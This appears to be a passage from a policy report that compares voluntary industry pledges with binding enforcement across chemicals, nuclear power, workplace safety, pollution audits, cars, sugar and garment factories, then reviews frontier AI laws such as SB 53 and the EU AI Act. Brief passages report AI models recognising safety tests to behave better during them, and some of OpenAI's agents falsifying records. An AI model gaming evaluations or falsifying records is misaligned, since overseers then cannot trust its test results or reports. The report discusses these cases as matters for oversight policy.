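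Responsible Care had better results on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% of the same baseline. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

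The two economists found opposite results for pollution and accidents, although they studied the same programme and it had no penalties in either case. The most likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, developers will be better at keeping promises that protect themselves, such as guarding their model weights against theft, than promises that mainly protect the public. This cannot be tested with the scorecards, because companies disclose so little about their security.

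### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, as critics had asked. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

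Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. They took the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out.

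A different measure could easily have changed the main finding. In a simple comparison from a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), emissions fell by 58,000 pounds more at the average member plant than at other plants. But members had higher emissions to begin with, and the percentage decline was about the same in both groups. The draft also has hints of a larger drop at members' plants in 2009 and 2010, which may mean that certification took several years to work or that the recession affected the two groups differently.

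Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

Two facts may explain this. First, the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Second, laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Auditors were therefore largely rechecking things the law already required.

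AI companies have also begun promising outside audits, most recently in the White House accord of September 2026. An audit that confirmed only that a developer followed its own procedures, and not that the procedures were adequate, would repeat the weakness of Responsible Care.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, another certified scheme, has a much better record. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996 as a standard for environmental management. A facility has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, which discourages firms that only want the certificate.

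Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, of which 151 were certified under ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, by the end of 2001. They modelled which facilities would seek certification, using their size, emissions, past violations and other characteristics, and used that model to adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities. Certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation of clean air rules by about 25 days a year.

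Most of that effect comes from the adjustment. Without it, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. The adjustment may well be right, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek certification, so a raw comparison would understate its benefits. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that other voluntary schemes might also explain part of the effect, since they did not know which ones the facilities had joined.

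They measured compliance with the law. They say they neither expect the standard to replace regulation nor claim it would work if regulation were weaker. Many violations come from managers not knowing the rules or not noticing a problem, and a good management system helps with both. It helps less where there are no rules to comply with.

In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel found that ISO 14001 attracted facilities that already polluted less than others, and that they cut their pollution further after adopting it. He contrasts this with earlier schemes that had no independent verification.

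Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so verification alone cannot explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care did not. Facilities chose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on companies that had joined under easier terms. Managers who choose an audit probably want to fix something, so audits may work best on willing companies, or the ISO studies may not have fully corrected for this selection effect.

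### When self-policing is more than symbolic

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records from 1993 to 2003 to study which American industrial facilities followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

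The finding about threats suggests that fear of a law does not fully explain why companies keep promises. A company that commits under direct threat may do only enough to end the threat. Close inspection seems to help more, perhaps because it keeps managers' attention on the promise after the threat has passed.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators rewarded them with less scrutiny, but the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean records. By contrast, Potoski and Prakash found that ISO 14001 certification helped facilities with past violations somewhat more than those with perfect records. ISO 14001's regular outside audits may explain the difference, because they make it harder for a careless company to make a promise and then do nothing.

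*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes, also found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether it improved its members' environmental performance. But combining studies does not remove their flaws, and many studies in this field are weak. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review of schemes that certify goods as sustainable, found 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

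### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year because they believed another accident anywhere could end the industry. Joseph Rees wrote about the institute in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

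The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect and grade each plant. It presents the results to the chief executives of all the companies in a closed meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant has to face people whose business that plant endangers. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance, so a bad inspection costs money even if nobody outside the industry hears of it.

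The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, backs up this system with its power to shut plants down. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox noted in 2000 that the institute had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Operators could therefore keep most disputes private, but a company that ignored its peers risked having its reactor shut down.

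Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history. A statistical comparison would be very hard to make because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft, almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, leaving few or no outsiders to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the institute. Still, the case shows that companies can inspect one another seriously for years, which the record of Responsible Care might lead readers to doubt.

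### Which conditions hold among AI developers

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. In his article for Tuck, King adds that successful programmes have a forum for revising their rules. AI developers have such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, and revise their own frameworks often enough, but they do less well on most of the conditions that distinguish the nuclear operators.

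| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care before 2002 | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can punish a member that breaks the rules | Yes, the federal regulator | In theory, by expulsion | Not under the pledges themselves |
| Knowledgeable outsiders inspect members | Yes, regularly | No | Sometimes, by invitation |
| Members see how they rank against each other | Yes, from inspections | Informally | Yes, but mostly from published documents |
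| Members have little reason to compete | Largely | No | No |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Strongly | Strongly | Only partly |
| Everyone accepts a measure of performance | Largely | For toxic emissions | No |

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. When Rees studied them, nuclear operators mostly sold electricity at regulated prices and did not take each other's customers, so they lost little by letting another operator's engineers into the control room. An AI developer that let in a competitor's engineers would give away the methods its lead depends on. Its inspectors have to come from somewhere else, such as METR or a government institute, and so far the developer usually decides what they may see and publish. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties an industry association can impose, so the Frontier Model Forum might also be unable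 to punish a member, even if the others wanted to.

The fortunes of AI developers are also less closely tied together. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to self-regulate. A catastrophe caused by one AI model would surely bring restrictions on all developers. But after a smaller accident, a rival that could present itself as more careful might gain customers. Developers therefore share a strong interest in preventing catastrophes but a much weaker one in preventing the smaller accidents that might lead to them.

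The small number of AI developers favours self-regulation. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, fewer than the operators who made the nuclear institute work, and each can watch the others' releases closely. Insurers could also help by linking a developer's premiums to its safety record. The White House and Seoul commitments do not include such a link, but insurers could create one without new legislation if they had inspection results they trusted.

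In other respects, the comparison with AI does not hold. A nuclear inspector returns to the same reactor, while an AI developer may have replaced its best model twice since the last inspection. The chemical studies also measure averages, and an average improvement is useful when the harm is pollution that adds up across plants, but much less useful if the main danger comes from a single careless developer.

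Researchers could not repeat the chemical studies for AI because very few comparable developers stayed out of the Seoul commitments. More importantly, the chemical figures existed only because the law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined Responsible Care. To prove that their voluntary commitments work, AI companies would need a similar reporting duty that also covered their competitors.

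## Trials and before-and-after comparisons of binding enforcement

Regulators sometimes choose by lottery which firms to inspect, or which to audit under new rules. A firm's attitude to safety does not affect whether it is chosen, so these lotteries avoid the selection effect that can bias studies of voluntary schemes. But every firm in them already had a legal duty, so they can show the effect of enforcing a law better, but not the effect of adding a law to a voluntary commitment. Evidence on the second effect comes from industries where binding rules replaced voluntary ones or ran alongside them. In every case something else changed at the same time, which makes the effect of the binding rules hard to isolate.

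### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs, reduced sales or put firms out of business.

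In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers had counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection because the paperwork has improved. Counts of reported AI incidents can likewise rise because reporting has improved.

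Levine told Congress that the study had the strength of a clinical trial, but reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated its evidence "moderate". The study was not quite an experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its names and had to choose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. It was still a good comparison, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

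Between 2001 and 2010, the federal regulator, OSHA, randomly selected workplaces for inspection from among 13,251 of the most hazardous. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the analysis that the same three researchers had planned in advance. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the selected workplaces over the year of selection and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected, and within three years it inspected 24% of those it had not selected. Both would have made any effect look smaller.

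The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period and a correction for those stray inspections probably explain much of the difference. A separate trial, described in the US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), found no statistically significant effect from either inspections or warning letters, though it could not rule out a modest benefit.

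Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries by roughly 3% to 9%. The effect is small, but an inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400, which works out to between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right. These figures leave out any injuries prevented at firms that fixed hazards because they feared an inspection.

Levine warned in testimony that OSHA's voluntary programme could appear to reduce injuries even if it did not, because a low injury rate is a condition of joining. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then appear to have improved after adopting the methods, so even a comparison over time would show an effect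 that the programme did not have.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Until the reforms described below, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the state's pollution board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed nothing risked losing its water and electricity.

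Plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the tests at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial, run with the board, of a different system at about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

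Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. About 37% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only about 10% in the repeat tests. The worst figures were for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but standard audits caught only 7%.

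At that rate, about one offender in eight gets caught. In the two-firm race described earlier, where an expected fine of 15 was enough to deter cheating, the actual fine would have to exceed 126, which is more than the prize for winning.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

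When a plant chooses its own auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency, because the plant can hire someone else next year if it dislikes an honest report. If a third party assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, the auditor loses nothing by writing a harsh report. That may not be enough on its own, because the auditor could still take a bribe, or keep the fee and make up the readings. Repeat tests make both riskier.

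Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The timing hints that linking pay to accuracy contributed, because reported pollution at these plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped as soon as accuracy affected pay.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that figure comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

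The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Plants cut their pollution where the penalties were severe and otherwise continued as before, so honest audits reduced pollution only because the board was prepared to act on them.

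Gujarat's board approved random assignment of auditors in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), one of the study's funders. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state adopted it in 2015. Even a regulator that had helped to run the trial therefore took three years to adopt the change after approving it.

The Gujarat result is directly relevant to the outside reviews that AI developers have begun to allow. Even an unpaid reviewer can face the conflict of interest that auditors had under Gujarat's old system, because a developer that chooses its reviewer can choose a more lenient one next time. Independence would still not be enough if the reviewers checked only procedures, as Responsible Care's auditors did.

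### Why more inspections did little

In a second trial in Gujarat, the same researchers doubled the rate of inspections at a group of plants and required inspectors to make the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When it chose, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit the plants it thought dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that an inspection the board chose reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect.

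The American evidence also suggests that the choice of which workplaces to inspect affects how many injuries inspections prevent. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to predict where they would help most.

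Random inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat because the California regulator chose workplaces only from dangerous industries. Inspectors in Gujarat were unlikely to do much about the moderate violations they found.

A regulator of frontier AI could inspect every company, since there are only a handful, but it would have trouble knowing where to look inside each one. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, and an inspector who read a random thousand of them would almost certainly have found nothing.

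### Carmakers' promise and the law that replaced it

In 1998 the European, Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre, the Europeans by 2008 and the others by 2009. None of the three met its target (DieselNet, *EU*).

Emissions did fall while the carmakers' promise was in force. Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* gives averages of 186 grams in 1995 and 158 in 2007, a drop equal to about 60% of the promised cut. The European Commission (2010) likewise judged that the promise had only partly achieved its aims. The Commission's strategy had also relied on fuel-economy labels and taxes, so not all of the progress was due to the promise.

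The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, points out that the carmakers had no binding way to divide the emissions cuts among themselves. Each association had promised an average emissions level, but no company had its own target, so any company could leave the expensive changes to the others. Emissions fell by only 0.6% to 2.2% a year between 1998 and 2006.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced carmakers' voluntary promise with a legal limit averaging 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The limit covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015 (IEA, *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*). A manufacturer over its limit had to pay for every excess gram on every car it sold, at a rate that reached €95 in 2019. At that rate, a company that sold a million cars and missed by three grams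 would owe €285 million. By 2015 the official average was about 120 grams, about 10 grams below the limit.

The regulation may not account for all of this, because the average was already falling faster well before the limit took effect. DieselNet's figures show drops of 3% in 2008 and 5% in 2009, both larger than in any year from 1998 to 2006. Carmakers had known since 2007 that a law was coming, and that threat may have sped up the fall. The recession may also have contributed, and DieselNet gives it as part of the reason for the 2009 drop. The campaign group Transport & Environment accepts in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the recession reduced car sales in late 2008, but adds that it was already clear by 2006 that the industry would miss its target.

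A larger problem is that the limit applied to laboratory test results. For example, manufacturers could legally improve a car's result by pumping up the tyres or testing a lighter version, and some technologies saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation compared official results with drivers' fuel records and found that cars sold in 2001 emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test. The gap was about 42% for cars sold in 2015, and most of the increase came after the regulation passed.

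If a manufacturer cut its cars' emissions in the test by 30% while the gap between test and road emissions widened that much, their emissions on the road fell by only about 9%.

The voluntary promise also relied on a laboratory test, so carmakers could game it before 2009. The law made gaming more profitable because carmakers now had to pay for each gram over the limit. The European Union introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and later required new cars to record the fuel they actually use, which at least lets officials see the gap between test results and real driving.

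In the most notorious case of gaming, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and fully switched on the nitrogen oxide controls only during them. AI models that recognise a safety test and behave better during it could defeat a binding test in the same way, without any engineer intending it.

### Sugar in food and in soft drinks

In 2016, the British government launched a voluntary programme to reduce sugar in food and announced a tax on sugary drinks. According to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Sugar reduction and reformulation progress report 2015 to 2020*, the voluntary programme asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contribute most to children's sugar intake. The tax, the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, took effect in 2018 and applies to drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per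 100 millilitres.

*Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* reports that the voluntary programme cut the amount of sugar in a typical product by 3.5%, while the levy cut the total amount of sugar sold in soft drinks by 34.3%. These figures measure different things, though people often quote them together.

Like-for-like comparisons still favour the levy by a wide margin. BeverageDaily's *Sugar content in soft drinks cut by nearly a third* (2019) gives official figures for total sugar sold in both groups up to 2018. Action on Sugar's *New report sugar reduction programme industry progress 2015 to 2020* reports that soft drink sales rose by 21.3%, which allows average sugar content to be calculated. If companies sold 21.3% more drink with 34.3% less sugar in total, the average drink contained about 46% less sugar.

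| Measure | Foods in the voluntary programme | Drinks covered by the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Total sugar sold, 2015 to 2018 | Up 2.6% | Down 21.6% |
| Average sugar content, 2015 to 2020 | Down 3.5% | Down about 46% |

Companies had slightly reduced the sugar in their products by 2018 but still sold more sugar overall, so the result depends on which measure is used. The figure for total sugar in food leaves out cakes, pastries and meals eaten away from home.

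Part of the levy's advantage came from factors other than compulsion. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, whereas sugar gives a biscuit much of its bulk and texture. Progress also varied by product within the voluntary programme, where only breakfast cereals and yoghurts were on course for the 20% target in 2019. Drinks companies had begun to cut sugar before the levy started, and customers were already moving towards diet drinks. The decline sped up between 2017 and 2018, around the levy's start, which suggests that the levy added to those trends.

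The improvement has lasted. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* reports that the sugar sold from these drinks fell 39.8% between 2015 and 2024, although people bought 13.5% more of the drinks. Total sugar sold is also harder to game than a laboratory test, and closer to what the government cares about. It still doesn't measure health, since people who drink less sugar may eat more of it.

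The levy let companies keep their recipes and pay, as the late parents in Haifa paid, but companies could also avoid it by getting below 5 grams, and many found a new recipe cheaper than the tax. A charge can therefore work without moral force if it costs more than complying does. That condition may be harder to meet in AI, where skipping a safeguard might be worth billions of dollars to a developer in a close race.

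### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers, according to a post on the LSE blog. Western clothing companies responded with two safety agreements. A group of mostly European brands, including H&M and Primark, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which they controlled themselves.

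Under the Accord, unions could take a company to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?* reports that most American retailers in Bangladesh refused to sign because of this legal enforceability and the open-ended cost. The Accord also required companies to stop buying from factories that stayed unsafe, which gave factory owners a strong reason to make repairs.

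In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) credits the Accord's terms with "sweeping change". Inspectors had found 131,953 serious hazards in the Accord's 1,621 factories and verified the repair of 97,235 of them (74%).

This is weaker evidence for binding rules than it seems, because the Alliance also paid for independent inspections and enforced repair plans. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concludes that the two schemes together improved conditions in many factories, but warns that they are not "panaceas". Fasterling's *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite* adds that the usual contrast between the schemes is too simple. Companies were free to join or ignore either one, and those that joined the Alliance also took on some legal obligations, such as funding it.

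The comparison is therefore between stronger and weaker contracts. Both schemes also began after the same disaster and under the same worldwide attention, and the Bangladeshi government started its own inspections. Companies chose which scheme to join, so those willing to accept the Accord's terms may already have cared more about safety. The repair figures show that the Accord was effective at getting hazards fixed, but not how much of that depended on the threat of court enforcement.

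Repairs are also only an indirect measure of whether workers survive. Collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Even so, a repaired fire door or reinforced column is better evidence of safety than a company's policy on fire doors.

Anner found much less improvement outside building safety. The government rejected more applications to register unions from late 2014, and buyers kept up commercial pressure on the factories. Enforcement improved the conditions that the contract covered, but other conditions still depended on the market.

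The two schemes also had limited coverage. NYU Stern (2017) counted 2,256 factories in them, out of more than 7,100 that produced for export. Those 2,256 factories employed about 63% of the industry's export workers, and the rest worked in factories that neither scheme inspected.

The Accord is the closest real example of the pledges that Han and colleagues modelled, since a company could refuse to join but faced sanctions if it joined and cheated. This design let the companies that objected most to enforceable promises stay out and write easier ones for themselves. A binding agreement among AI developers could likewise fail to attract the most reluctant companies unless governments made joining compulsory.

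### What enforcement needs in order to work

A legal duty is not enough by itself. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment comparing two binding systems in Surat, Gujarat. Researchers randomly assigned some plants to a market where they needed permits to emit particulates and could trade those permits with each other. The other plants stayed under the ordinary limits. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less.

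In a later version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues report that these plants held enough permits 99% of the time. ThePrint contrasts this with 66% compliance under the ordinary rules, though holding enough permits and staying below a limit are different requirements. The difference in emissions is better evidence, and it arose among plants that were all subject to legal requirements.

The duty has to be something an outsider can measure, such as grams of carbon dioxide, grams of sugar, or whether a company published a system card by a certain date. Outsiders can't measure "adequate safeguards", so a law that copied the phrase from a safety framework would be about as hard to enforce as the framework. The car case also shows that companies will aim at whatever the regulator measures. The measure therefore needs to be close to the harm, and the regulator has to be free to change the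 test when its results stop matching reality. Nobody has yet agreed on a measure that good for dangerous AI capabilities.

An auditor the company did not choose has to do the checking, and someone else has to check the auditor's work. Gujarat's old system had qualified auditors, standard forms and harsh penalties on paper, but it still produced false reports. Central payment and repeat tests cost about $1,300 more per plant, including what the plants spent on reducing pollution, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. AI audits would cost far more, but little compared with training a frontier model.

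To deter offences, penalties must cost more than offenders save by not complying, and offenders must expect to pay them. Students in the laboratory games knew that their offences would be visible, while plant operators in Gujarat learned which offences the board would overlook.

The regulator also needs the power, the staff and the will to act. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's electricity and sometimes did, but it had about 20,000 plants to watch. It mostly filed the audit reports without using them because it didn't believe them. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee but would find it much harder to hire people who understand the systems, since the developers want the same people and can pay them more. It would also need access to models before release, because some of the danger begins then.

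Even good enforcement produced fairly small average improvements in these trials, such as the 3% to 9% fall in serious injuries. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction in pollution, which is more encouraging for anyone worried about a single careless developer. Those plants also faced the greatest threat of punishment from the board, so an AI regulator seeking the same result would have to be willing to shut down the worst offender, even if that company had the best model.

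## Early evidence from binding AI laws

The first binding laws on frontier AI mostly penalise companies for not following the safety frameworks they wrote themselves, and companies still choose what to promise. California's law took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether such laws make AI safer, but there is already some evidence of how companies adapt to them.

### How California's law works

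The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The law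 sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could describe its thresholds in detail and set them very high.

SB 53 then requires the company to comply with its framework. The company can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalises companies for breaching their frameworks but allows them to weaken or drop the commitments in them. If Anthropic's pause commitment had been part of its legal framework, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 by publishing the new text with an explanation, as it did.

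By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the law had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not easily have published its model card three weeks late. The law exempts releases made mainly for evaluation, but Google would have struggled to argue that this applied to a model open to free users of an app.

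Some of the danger arises before release, so large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and due every three months by default.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they kill or injure someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it arguably did not count. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but the deception must also reveal a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from public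 records requests, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers be required to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security.

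SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who could reveal breaches that outsiders cannot see, such as poor security for model weights. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

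The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty also applies to materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS, concludes that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale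 manipulation and violations of rights.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, so a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it meets them by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

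Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with the legislature as a condition of signing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

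Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the country. According to CSIS, California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations but removed the requirement before their bills became law.

| Law | Applies from | Outside checks on the developer |
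|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The Commission can run its own evaluations |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must disclose whether they used any |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers must disclose whether they used any |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California has since moved closer to Illinois. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. One creates a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As in Gujarat, the value of these audits will depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditor.

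### What companies have changed

More companies published frameworks as the European and Californian deadlines approached, but the Seoul deadline fell in the same period, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the laws.

The laws more clearly led companies to publish a new kind of document. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework required by California law and as a public summary of the one it must have under the EU code. Both companies kept their older policies as voluntary documents.

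A company that wants to do more than the law requires has good reason to keep two documents, since it may not want to face penalties for missing its own higher standard. But the law may then not cover its most demanding promises. The best example of a developer slowing down under its own rules is OpenAI's pause in work on Astra, which it made under the *Preparedness Framework*, a document it does not treat as its legal framework. The new framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI could still break SB 53 by lying about how it manages catastrophic risk under the *Preparedness Framework*, but perhaps not by failing to follow it.

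Mistral's case shows another limit. The company signed the EU code without publishing a framework, so the public knows no more about its safety practices than before, although European officials may know much more.

### The complaint against OpenAI

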